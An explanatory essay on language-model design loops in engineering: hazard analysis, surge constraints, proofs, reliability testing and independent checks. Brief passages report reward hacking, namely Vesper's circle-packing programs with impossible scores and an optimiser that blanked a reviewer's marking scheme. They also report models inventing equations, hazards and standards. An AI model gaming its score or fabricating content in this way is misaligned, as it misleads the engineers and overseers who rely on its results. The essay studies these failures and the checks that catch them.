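In another task, the models had to find which single line failures would do the most harm. All four flagged a line whose loss raises cost by 21.6%. Three also found a line whose loss leaves the grid with no feasible solution, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. It had been one of the two careful models on the cost task, so good judgement on one task doesn't guarantee good judgement on another.

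### Is a written reason evidence that the model considered a constraint?

Many design loops ask the model to explain its designs. A reviewer who reads that a design "allows for wind" may mark the wind requirement as met. Although the explanation suggests that the model considered wind, it is poor evidence that the design can withstand it.

In the first round of the stent run, the model proposed longer straight sections and warned of a "diameter risk". It predicted an inner diameter of 21.222 mm, below the 21.249 mm minimum. It submitted the design as an experiment despite expecting it to break the constraint, which was reasonable because the loop would reject the design if it failed. The model also predicted too small a diameter for another design in that round, but that design met the diameter limit and failed on shortening, which the model had expected to be within the limit.

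The model's predictions became much more accurate in later rounds, when it had results to learn from. It gets no such results for a constraint missing from the simulator, so its claims about that constraint stay as unreliable as first guesses. Its confident reasons can be wrong even about something the simulator does check, as when it wrongly declared 800 kW the minimum heat pump size in the Naples run.

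Guo and Bereyhi published two summaries of Gemini's reasoning. In one, the model lists every constraint of the closest-point problem and correctly explains how to enforce each, but reaches its output limit before working out the numbers. A reviewer who checked only whether the reasoning covered the constraints would have passed it. The other summary includes the sentence "I verify that my logic is correct" without showing what the model checked. Its totals do add up, but readers have to do the addition themselves to confirm this.

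A model can also justify a design with invented facts. Of the failure labels in EngDesign, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were for made-up content, such as equations or parameters with no basis in the task or the field. If a model doesn't know the permitted load on a roof and guesses, its explanation will read much like one based on the building's drawings, so a reviewer needs the source of each such number.

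A model's confidence may not help identify its guesses. Bernier and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's confidence with its success in meeting constraints on the 14-bus grid. Confidence and success rate differed by roughly 70 percentage points on average, a calibration error of about 0.70, where 0 is perfect. Larger models may be better calibrated, but that would need to be measured on the task at hand.

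Some parts of an explanation are easy to check. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes measuring what share of the numbers in a model's report match the solver's output within a tolerance, and how often a system declines to report results after a check fails. These measures catch misreported numbers, but a report whose numbers are all accurate can still omit a requirement.

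An engineer can test whether a stated reason affected the design by changing the fact behind it and running the model again. The stent experiment did this by swapping the strain results. Late in the run, both repeats with the true results targeted the most strained crowns, while neither repeat with the swapped results did. This pattern indicates that the changes to individual crowns depended on the data, but two repeats of each kind are too few for a statistical conclusion.

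The same method could test whether a model takes account of a snow load stated in the task description. The engineer doubles the load and checks whether the roof structure gets stronger. If it doesn't, either the model ignored the snow load or some other load already required a roof that strong, and she can find out which with a separate calculation. But she can run this test only for requirements she has already thought of.

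## Can missing constraints be found and written down?

Engineers use *hazard analysis*, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, to look for requirements that nobody has thought of yet. They use the results to write safety requirements. The main methods differ in where the search starts.

### Parts, deviations and losses

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer considers how each component could fail and predicts the effect on the whole system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) calls this a bottom-up approach. For a water pumping station, she might write that a motor can burn out, that the station then loses a third of its flow, and that a standby pump would make up the loss.

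A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a system could deviate from its intended behavior. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, trace the method to the chemical company ICI in 1963. A team of engineers takes one pipe or vessel at a time, writes down how it should behave, and lists possible deviations by combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow and pressure. For "no flow", Haugen and Rausand list nine causes, including a blockage, a burst pipe and a wrongly fitted valve. The team then records the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed.

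System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that older methods miss accidents in which every part meets its requirements. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The programmers had started it early to spread the processor's load, and it shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

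Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. Leveson created STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, so the claim deserves some caution.

A HAZOP needs a fairly complete design, so teams usually run it as a final check. Because STPA can start from a rough concept, its constraints can go into the scoring function before the search begins.

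### A pump station, from losses to a constraint

Suppose a station pumps 100 litres of water per second through a 3 km steel main to a tank 60 m higher. A design loop chooses the pumps and the pipe diameter. Its score is the cost of equipment and electricity plus a penalty for unmet demand, calculated with a simulator that assumes steady flow.

An STPA begins by identifying the losses, which here are illness from contaminated water, injury or damage from a burst main, and a town without water.

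The next step is to identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. In this station, the pressure in the main could exceed what the pipe can bear, it could fall below the pressure outside and let dirty water leak in, or the tank could run dry. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as keeping the pressure in the main above the pressure outside.

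The engineer then draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what information comes back. In this station, an operator sets a target water level, and an automatic controller reads the level in the tank and starts or stops the pumps.

Thomas (2019) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe and turns each into a requirement. Applied to the pump controller, they might give:

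| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The controller doesn't start a pump when the tank is low | Start a pump before the tank reaches its reserve level |
| Given when it causes harm | It starts a pump at full speed into a half-empty main | Fill the main slowly first |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It restarts the pumps while pressure waves are still travelling | Wait until the pressure settles |
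| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It cuts short a pump's gradual slowdown | Complete the slowdown |

In the last step, the engineer looks for why these things might happen, and for cases in which the controller gives a safe command that the equipment doesn't carry out. In a power failure, for example, the pumps all stop at once even though the controller is ordering them to run.

The water in the main keeps moving uphill, so the pressure behind it collapses. If the flow stops suddenly, the pressure drop, expressed as the height of a column of water, is

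$$\Delta h = \frac{a\,v}{g}$$

where $a$ is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe (about 1,200 m/s for steel), $v$ is the speed of the water and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². "Suddenly" here means in less than the 5 seconds that a wave needs to reach the tank and return. In a pipe 300 mm wide, the water moves at 1.415 m/s and the drop is 173 m.

The normal pressure at the pumps is only about 80 m, with 60 m for the hill and 20 m for friction. The pressure can't fall the full 173 m, because at about 10 m below atmospheric pressure the water starts to boil and form pockets of vapour. While the pressure is low, groundwater can enter through any leak. When the pockets collapse and the water rejoins, the pressure jumps. *Surge Analysis and Engineering Design for a Somerset Pump Station* (2013) lists burst pipes and dirty water entering the pipe among the results of such surges, and the US Army manual *TM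 5-813-9* warns that flow reversing after a power failure can slam the station's one-way valves shut.

The analysis therefore ends with the constraint that pressure throughout the main must stay above atmospheric and below the pipe's rating after all the pumps lose power. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, such as an air vessel, which is a tank of compressed air that pushes water into the main when the pumps stop.

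The power never fails in the loop's simulator, so the search will remove an air vessel, just as it would remove backup cooling from the Naples building. Optimizing for the score can also make the surge worse. A 400 mm pipe would reduce the sudden drop to 97 m, but the loop will select the 300 mm pipe if it saves more on pipe than it adds in electricity costs. Programs that calculate surge already exist, so the loop can check the constraint once somebody has written it down.

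Methods other than STPA could also find this constraint. A HAZOP team would probably find it by considering "reverse flow". Haugen and Rausand's example of reverse flow is back-flow when a system shuts down. An FMEA that examines one pump at a time could miss it. But every method depends on someone knowing what water does when pumps stop. Engineers Australia (2017) tells designers that the main requirement for avoiding surge damage is knowing that surge is likely.

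### What language models find, miss and invent

Hazard analysis is slow and involves filling in many tables, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early trial, used ChatGPT for STPA on an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. It judged ChatGPT inadequate without human help. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini did STPA alone.

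Newer models still have trouble. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from the car industry's hazard analyses and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. In every case a car drives forward without a command, but the road, weather, speeds and traffic vary. The models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the danger.

With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.20 for describing the chain of events leading to harm, because the models tended to leave out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. The marking may be a little harsh. In one published example, the expert's answer mentions a downhill road and a vehicle 33 m ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. The scenario as printed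 includes the distance but not the slope.

Their risk ratings were also poor. In the car industry's method, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid a crash. A table converts these ratings into a class, from QM (ordinary quality control is enough), then A up to D. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives every class equal weight. A few simple rules without a language model scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

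Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of class A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated as QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. This error is dangerous because an engineer who accepted those ratings would drop all the special safety requirements.

Models also invent hazards. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave a plant's piping diagram to four models, including GPT-4o. The models' worksheets resembled the expert's, with text similarity scores above 86%, but only 19–37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, so even at the 37% rate an engineer would have to recognise that about 21 of them were wrong. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures rather than equipment. These models are old by now, but Wu and colleagues also found that output could look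 more correct than it was.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues warn in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) that language-model tools can cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) reports related faults in model-written engineering documents, including unsupported estimates and requirements fixed too early. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), models suggest useful failure modes but rate their risk inconsistently, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025).

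Software can prevent some omissions. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Its output listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. However, the model also writes the list of controllers, so if it omits a maintenance crew who can close a valve by hand, the tool creates no entries for their actions.

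The tests by Wu, Lee and their colleagues compare a model's answers with an expert's. They don't measure how often a model finds a real hazard that the experts missed, which is what an engineer looking for missing constraints would most like to know. Finding even one such hazard might justify reading 21 false ones, if the engineer is still reading patiently enough to recognise it.

### Letting people revise the constraints first

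A language model can also write the constraints instead of the design. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) tests this on a small quadcopter and a line-following wheeled robot. GPT-5.5 received the requirements and a summary of the data in the parts catalogues, and wrote an engineering model of equations, constraints and objectives. The researchers corrected the model directly or by asking GPT-5.5 for changes. A conventional solver then searched all possible combinations of parts, about 77 billion for the quadcopter and 22 trillion for the wheeled robot.

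The solver returned every design that no other design beats on cost, speed and payload together. This result is guaranteed only for the finished model and the listed parts.

One of the quadcopter's 34 constraints requires ten minutes of flight:

$$t = \frac{\alpha E}{P_h + P_a} \ge 600 \text{ s}$$

Here $E$ is the energy listed for the battery, $P_h$ is the power needed to hover with a 300 g load, $P_a$ is the 5 W used by the electronics, and $\alpha = 0.80$ is the share of the listed energy that the quadcopter can use. An engineer can read the 0.80 and object to it. If she changed it to 1, a design that previously reached only 480 seconds would pass.

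Revisions of this kind had large effects. Wilhelm and colleagues found the 43 best designs under an early version of the wheeled robot's model. Of these, 19 broke a constraint in the finished model. The other 24 met every constraint, but the finished model's best designs beat all of them. Between the two versions, the researchers had added drag at the robot's rear contact point, chosen more cautious constants and included facts from earlier physical observations.

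An expert had separately written a model of the same robot from the same requirements. Only 29 of the expert model's 69 best designs met every constraint in the finished GPT-5.5 model, and only 7 of the GPT-5.5 model's 34 best designs met every constraint in the expert's. The two models differed most on the battery, because the expert assumed that the robot could use all the listed energy.

GPT-5.5 also designed 30 robots directly, without a solver or the finished model. Of these, 23 broke at least one constraint, and the other 7 lacked the data for a full check. However, GPT-5.5 had never seen those constraints, and 34 of the expert model's 69 best designs broke them too, so breaking a constraint doesn't prove that a robot wouldn't work.

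Explicit constraints let people see where they disagree. If the disagreement is about how much energy the battery delivers, someone can measure it. When the language model picks parts directly, its assumption about the battery may never be stated. However, comparing the two engineering models would not reveal a constraint that both omit.

### Review by a second model

Reading constraints and designs takes experts' time, so some systems use another language model as the reviewer. One of them, Vesper, stops suspected reward hacks from becoming parents of later candidates (*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*).

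Vesper's task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and maximize the sum of their radii. The reviewer, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, flagged 7.8% of the candidates from the stronger GPT-5.2-codex in one set-up and 16.6% in another, but none of those from a second copy of itself. The paper concludes that more capable models hack more, which may be right, but each figure averages only two runs, and the paper doesn't report how often the reviewer was wrong. A weak reviewer might also be worse at noticing hacks that resemble its own work.

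Without the reviewer, some GPT-5.2-codex programs scored above ten billion. The researchers discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining result was 2.63599, the same as the best result with the reviewer. The circles can't cover more area than the square, so their radii can't add up to more than $\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$, and any score above 3 must be invalid. This cut-off would miss a hack that scored 2.7, which only the reviewer could catch.

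*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search run for months against model reviewers in legal work and code review. The reviewers rewarded surface qualities such as tidy structure and helpful comments, and gave too little weight to faults that could be found only by working out what the code would do. In one early prototype, an optimiser was rewriting a reviewer's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The optimiser replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The reviewer stopped giving ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the change.

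Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks overrule the reviewer's approval, but never the reverse. This works well when someone has written the constraint as a check, but when the constraint is missing, an engineer has only the reviewer's opinion to rely on.

Model reviewers do much better when they have an expert's answer to compare against. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-Max to mark the car hazard analyses this way, and its marks on 180 samples correlated at 0.81 to 0.95 with those of certified engineers. But an engineer looking for a missing constraint has no expert answer to give the reviewer.

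Different models may also miss the same things. All nine models in that study scored 0.20 or less on the chain of events, so asking a second one might not help much. Combining their answers would help if they miss different details, but the averages don't show whether they do.

### What a proof covers

With a formal specification, a solver can sometimes prove that a design meets every written requirement, including in situations that nobody simulated. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, describe a system called S2C that does this for controllers, the rules that adjust a machine while it runs. Control engineers call the machine the plant, and S2C represents it with linear equations:

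$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + Ew, \qquad z = C_z x + D_z u$$

The state $x$ might contain speeds and temperatures, $u$ is what the controller does, $w$ is any outside disturbance, and $z$ contains the quantities that should stay small. The controller computes $u = Kx$, where $K$ is a fixed table of numbers.

A user asks in ordinary words for something like "settling time under 3s with strong disturbance rejection". A language model turns this into numerical targets, and a solver looks for a suitable $K$. If it succeeds, the result comes with a proof that, for a plant starting at rest,

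$$\int_0^\infty |z|^2\,dt \;\le\; \gamma^2 \int_0^\infty |w|^2\,dt$$

for every disturbance of finite energy. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the energy in $z$ can be at most a quarter of the energy in the disturbance. "H-infinity" is the name for this worst-case measure. The proof is far stronger than a set of simulations, because it covers disturbances that nobody thought of, provided that they enter the plant through $E$.

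S2C also proves that the plant's own motions die away at a minimum rate. It measures overshoot, which is how far a quantity swings past its target, in 50 simulations per design, but it doesn't prove or enforce a limit on overshoot.

The system found a stabilising controller for all 14 test plants, which have only two to four state variables, while a single attempt by the solver succeeded on 57%. When a specification can't be met, a language model revises it, for example by accepting a larger $\gamma$, and the solver tries again. The user could therefore receive a valid proof that the controller meets a weaker requirement than the one she asked for, so she should compare the two. The proven $\gamma$ was typically 10% better than the target.

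The proof covers only the linear model defined by the matrices $A$, $B$ and $E$. A real pump station is not linear, because friction grows with roughly the square of the flow, a pump can't exceed its maximum speed, and water can turn to vapour. A linear model can be a good approximation near normal operation, but it no longer describes the station well after a power failure, so the proof does not cover the burst main.

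Engineers can avoid the modelling problem when an older design supplies the specification. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had rewritten an arithmetic circuit for its AI chips to remove unnecessary bits. The new version had to pass checks that it still worked correctly. Engineers can do such a check by feeding the same inputs to both circuits in software and using a solver to search for an input that makes the outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the circuits compute the same thing. For a circuit with two 32-bit inputs, the proof covers about 18 billion billion combinations, far too many to test one by one.

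When a new circuit replaces an old one, the old circuit completely specifies what the new one must compute, so nobody has to write a specification. The new circuit would inherit any mistake in the old one, and engineers still have to check the new circuit's speed and heat separately. A cheaper pump station can't be specified this way, because it isn't supposed to behave exactly like an existing station.

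### Can a specification be complete?

A proof can verify that a design meets its specification but can't validate the specification itself, so an engineer needs other evidence that nothing is missing from it. She can look at records of past accidents or ask two teams to do the hazard analysis separately.

Comparing two teams' lists of hazards also gives a rough estimate of how many both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first team found three quarters of the second team's hazards (18 of 24), so its 30 hazards are probably about three quarters of the total, which would be 40. Together the teams found 36, so about four hazards remain unfound.

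This works only if the teams overlook things independently. Two teams of bridge designers in 1938 would probably both have omitted the twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and no one could have inferred it from their lists. Two language models trained on much the same text have a similar problem.

Full specification may well be practical for many projects. Most plants resemble earlier ones, and engineers need to discover a constraint such as the surge limit only once. The Army's pump manual already includes a surge checklist. For a given diagram, the HAZOP guide words and the four types of unsafe command produce a finite list of questions, and language models reduce the work of drafting the answers. A specification can also be cautious instead of exact. For example, if it requires that the pressure in a main never fall below the pressure outside, engineers don't need to model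 how dirty the groundwater is.

One reason to doubt that missing constraints can be found and written down is that ordinary requirements don't determine a single engineering model. The two robot models gave conflicting results for most of each other's best designs. A better language model would not have resolved the disagreement about the battery, which required a measurement. A specification can also become incomplete later. The Mars lander's requirements could safely omit the false signals until somebody decided to start the software early.

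Adding constraints can even cause accidents. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software sensibly stopped pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software did not detect the landing. It kept blocking reverse thrust, as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

Writing down every constraint therefore looks realistic for a component with a trusted reference, such as the arithmetic circuit. For a familiar kind of plant that stays close to earlier examples, engineers can probably leave only small gaps. A complete list is least realistic for the unusual designs that make a design loop attractive, because the accident records and checklists come from plants that worked differently.

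## What can check a chosen design independently of its score?

An engineer who can't be sure that her list of constraints is complete needs evidence about the winning design that doesn't come from the score. A check is useful only if the design could fail it when the score is wrong, so a second run in the same simulator doesn't help. The less a check shares with the scoring function, the more independent it is. It can use different assumptions, different software, or results that weren't used in the search, or it can be done by people who didn't write the scoring function.

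### Separate checks can fail together

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

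Different versions of a program can fail together more often than they would if their failures were unrelated, partly because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of the hard inputs and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs. If the versions fail independently on the hard inputs, two of them will fail together on about one input in 20,000, compared with about one in two million if they failed independently across all inputs.

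People often combine checks without testing whether they miss the same hazards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 60%, multiplies their miss rates (20% and 40%), and concludes that only 8% of hazards get past both. If the AI misses everything the person misses, the true figure is 20%.

Checkers of different kinds seem less likely to miss the same faults. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based program caught 71% of the faults that researchers had planted in medical agents' work, and a majority vote of language models caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, about what one would expect if their misses were unrelated. The original test's grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

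In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. This suggests that adding more reviewers may not be enough to catch a missing constraint.

### Scenarios the search has already used

Suppose a loop scores each design on 100 randomly chosen days of weather and demand, and the winner meets demand on all of them. This would be good evidence that the design rarely fails if the engineer had picked it before the test, because a design that fails on more than 5% of days has at most a $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, chance of passing all 100.

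But the search picked the design because it got through those days. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) sets out the theory for convex problems, which are roughly those where a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. In such a problem with $d$ adjustable values, at most $d$ of the scenarios determine the best design. The optimiser has fitted the design to those days with nothing to spare, so passing them proves little. If $V$ is the share of all possible days on which the design fails, and $N$ is the number of days used, the standard result is

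$$P(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With ten adjustable values, 100 days and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the right-hand side is 97%, and the true probability is that high in the worst case. The loop would need about 370 days to bring this bound below 1%, whereas a design fixed in advance would need only 90. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) uses this kind of calculation to decide how many scenarios a power-plant schedule needs. A design loop with on/off switches isn't convex, so these numbers are only an illustration for such a loop.

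Searches run by language models show some sign of the same problem. *MOSAIC* (2026) cites benchmarking in which problem-solving rules evolved by language models did poorly on cases unlike the ones used to evolve them. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) warns of overfitting to the evaluation tool, including its models of the radio channel. By contrast, *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) conjectures that a language model's prior knowledge limits overfitting by steering the search towards sensible programs. That may well be true of ordinary designs, but a safety case should not rely on it.

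An engineer can hold some scenarios back from the search and run only the final design on them. If the design fails and she returns it to the search, the held-back scenarios have influenced the search and she needs new ones. To test conditions that the original data lack, she needs scenarios from another source. For example, if the original data come from 2024, more days from that year can't show what happens in a hotter one.

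### Hand calculations and second simulators

The easiest independent check is a calculation on paper. The limit on sunlight entering a box showed that the solar scores were impossible, and the surge formula takes a minute to apply to a pump station. Neither calculation gives a precise answer, but both are useful because they start from physics rather than the simulator's code.

Solving a problem from scratch is a more independent check than reading the model's solution, because a reader who follows each step tends to accept the starting assumptions. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), about a quarter of engineering students said they checked AI answers by re-solving the problem, and slightly more said they traced the AI's steps.

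A second simulator takes more work because somebody has to model the system again, but it can find errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) asked language models to write simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models failed obviously on 9.9% of tasks, producing nothing that a solver could run. On another 17.1%, their simulations ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect. The paper suggests comparing independently generated simulations, possibly in different software. Such comparisons can also catch human errors. On the two easier levels, the best proprietary model exposed about as many human mistakes in the tasks and reference answers as it made itself.

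Two simulators will nearly always disagree somewhat, so the engineer has to decide whether the difference matters. Even an error that leaves the ranking of designs unchanged can matter for a safety limit. A simulator that underestimates the pressure in every pipe by the same amount may rank the pipes correctly but still show one as safe when it would burst.

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this judgement. They introduced a flaw into one calculation in a simulator of computer systems and asked 13 models to choose the best of several designs. The two problems in each pair had the same flaw, the same candidates and the same design ranked first by the simulator, but they had different workloads, and that design was truly best for only one of them. A model that always chose the simulator's top-ranked design would therefore score 50%.

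GPT-6 Sol chose correctly in about 95% of the cases where the simulator was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. For Grok 4.7 the figures were about 77% and 57%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well with the flawed simulator as with the sound one. A model could describe the flaw correctly and still choose the wrong design.

Hwang and colleagues also gave two of the models the simulator's code and settings without its results. Both models judged at least about as well as they did with all the material, and adding either the predictions or the execution records made their judgments worse. The test covered only two models, but it suggests that a reviewer should study the simulator before learning which design won.

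### Varying the inputs, and keeping a margin

Next, the engineer can vary the loads, dimensions and material properties and see whether the design still works. A design with no safety margin will fail in about half of these variations.

The 55 mm column from earlier buckles at exactly its expected load of 100 kN. Suppose the real load varies around 100 kN with a standard deviation of 10 kN, and the column's strength varies with a standard deviation of 5% of its average. If both follow the normal distribution, the chance that the load exceeds the strength depends on the number of standard deviations between the two averages:

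$$\beta = \frac{\mu_{\text{strength}} - \mu_{\text{load}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{strength}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{load}}^2}}$$

| Average buckling strength | Mass of solid bar | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kN | 56.4 kg | 50% |
| 120 kN | 61.8 kg | 4.3% |
| 150 kN | 69.1 kg | 0.003% |

A *safety margin* is capacity beyond the expected demand, included to cover errors and events nobody modelled. Here a 50% margin adds 12.7 kg. If the score penalizes mass and checks only the expected load, the search will remove those 12.7 kg. If the Naples heat pumps had come in steps of 10 kW instead of 50, the loop would have chosen 670 kW and lost most of its 5% margin.

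A margin can be written into the score, but it protects only the quantity it applies to. If the score requires a column to carry 150 kN, the search will stop at 150 kN. If the score checks only stress and requires a 50% margin on it, the bar grows from 29 mm to 36 mm and still buckles at 17.5 kN, less than a fifth of its load. Someone also has to justify the size of the margin. The unsupported requirements in *Trust at Your Own Peril* included exact temperature limits with no standard or analysis behind them.

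*Reliability-based design* replaces the fixed margin with a target probability. The optimiser minimises cost subject to

$$\Pr[G_i < 0] \le 1 - R_t \quad \text{for every requirement } i,$$

where $G_i$ is negative if the design fails requirement $i$, and $R_t$ is the target reliability.

Jiang, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Generative Reliability-Based Design Optimization Using In-Context Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to propose designs. They tested each design under many random variations, using a fast statistical approximation of each requirement. They then gave the model the design's cost and a single penalty, which grew with the square of any shortfall in reliability, and the model proposed the next design.

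In a small mathematical example with a reliability target of 0.98, the cost fell from 9.75 to 6.43. Reliability gradually fell too, ending at 0.9834 and 0.9805 on two of the three requirements. A genetic algorithm's design had a 4% higher cost. It was perfectly reliable on one of those two requirements but slightly missed the target on the other, at 0.9787.

The larger example was a car's resistance to a side impact, with nine adjustable values, ten requirements and a reliability target of 0.90. The language model's final design was 26% lighter than the starting one, and its three tightest requirements had reliabilities of 0.902, 0.905 and 0.927. A standard analytical method found a design about 6% lighter still, with three requirements at exactly 0.90. So optimisers in general use up the margin above the target, and here the language model used up less of it than the analytical method did.

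Each requirement has its own target, but the car is less likely to meet all ten at once. Based on the reported figures, it would do so in 73% to 90% of cases, depending on how much the failures overlap. Failure probabilities also depend heavily on the assumed variation. If the load on the 150 kN column varied twice as much as the engineer thought, its chance of failure would rise from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 100.

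### How many tests would be enough?

A physical test is the most independent check so far because it includes physics that nobody modelled. But it is a poor way to show that failures are very rare.

Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ trials pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

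To show fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, an engineer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one trial an hour, day and night, that takes almost three and a half years. If she allows for one failure, she needs about 47,000 trials. Even the modest 98% target in the example by Jiang and colleagues would take 149 trials without a failure. If a pump station loses power in ten trials and never fails, that shows only that it fails in less than 26% of power losses.

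Butler and Finelli consider a much stricter requirement for aircraft computers, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. At that rate, testing a single computer until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 computers at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

They find an exception when a system acts only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, which reduces the expected wait to 16 days. A simulator can run tests at that speed, but then the evidence again depends on the simulator's assumptions.

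Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A good track record alone gives limited confidence in a design. After a year without failure, the chance of a second year without failure is 50:50. By the same reasoning, if a design loop has produced ten sound designs out of ten, the chance that the next one is sound is 11/12, or 92%. Engineers can justify more confidence than this if they already had good reason to trust the design, but that earlier trust needs its own evidence.

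After a fix, the engineer can't simply carry over the earlier clean trials, because the design is now a new one and, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can do unlimited damage. Their figures for one military-style control program also show diminishing returns, since making failures 3.6 times rarer took about 12 times as much testing.

Very reliable products do exist. US telephone switches reportedly had only three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from many copies in service, not from tests beforehand. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong".

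Engineers can test a structure above its normal load, which is why nobody loads a bridge 30,000 times before opening it. A column that holds 150 kN will almost certainly hold 100 kN, so an engineer can learn more from one overload test than from thousands at the normal load. This works when increasing a single quantity, such as load, brings the system steadily closer to failure, but not when failure depends on an unlucky sequence of events, as with the Mars lander's false leg signals.

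### Putting the design into service gradually

Staged introduction extends testing into real use, starting with a few copies and keeping the old equipment ready to take over. The formula above gives a rough guide to how quickly to add more. If ten pump stations have run for a year without failure, an observer with no other knowledge would put the chance of at least one failure at 50% over the next ten station-years of operation, and at 9% over the next one.

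Littlewood and Strigini describe a related practice in conventional engineering, where engineers change only a small part of a trusted product to make a new one and test the changed part thoroughly. They warn that this argument depends on the new product being similar to the old one. A design loop can change many settings at once, so the engineer may have to introduce its changes one at a time, even though the score was calculated for all of them together. Rare events remain a problem because a station can run for years without a power failure, leaving no evidence about surge in its record.

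### Jet engines in four weeks

In spring 2026, MIT ran the JARVIS Challenge to see whether AI could shorten the cycle of designing, building and testing hardware. *Can AI build a jet engine?* (MIT, 2026) describes the result. Thirty-one undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to make a small jet engine with 50–100 pounds of thrust that could complete five one-minute runs. They had practically unlimited access to leading language models, as well as professional design software, workshops and component test rigs. Staff reviewed their progress every week and supervised safety.

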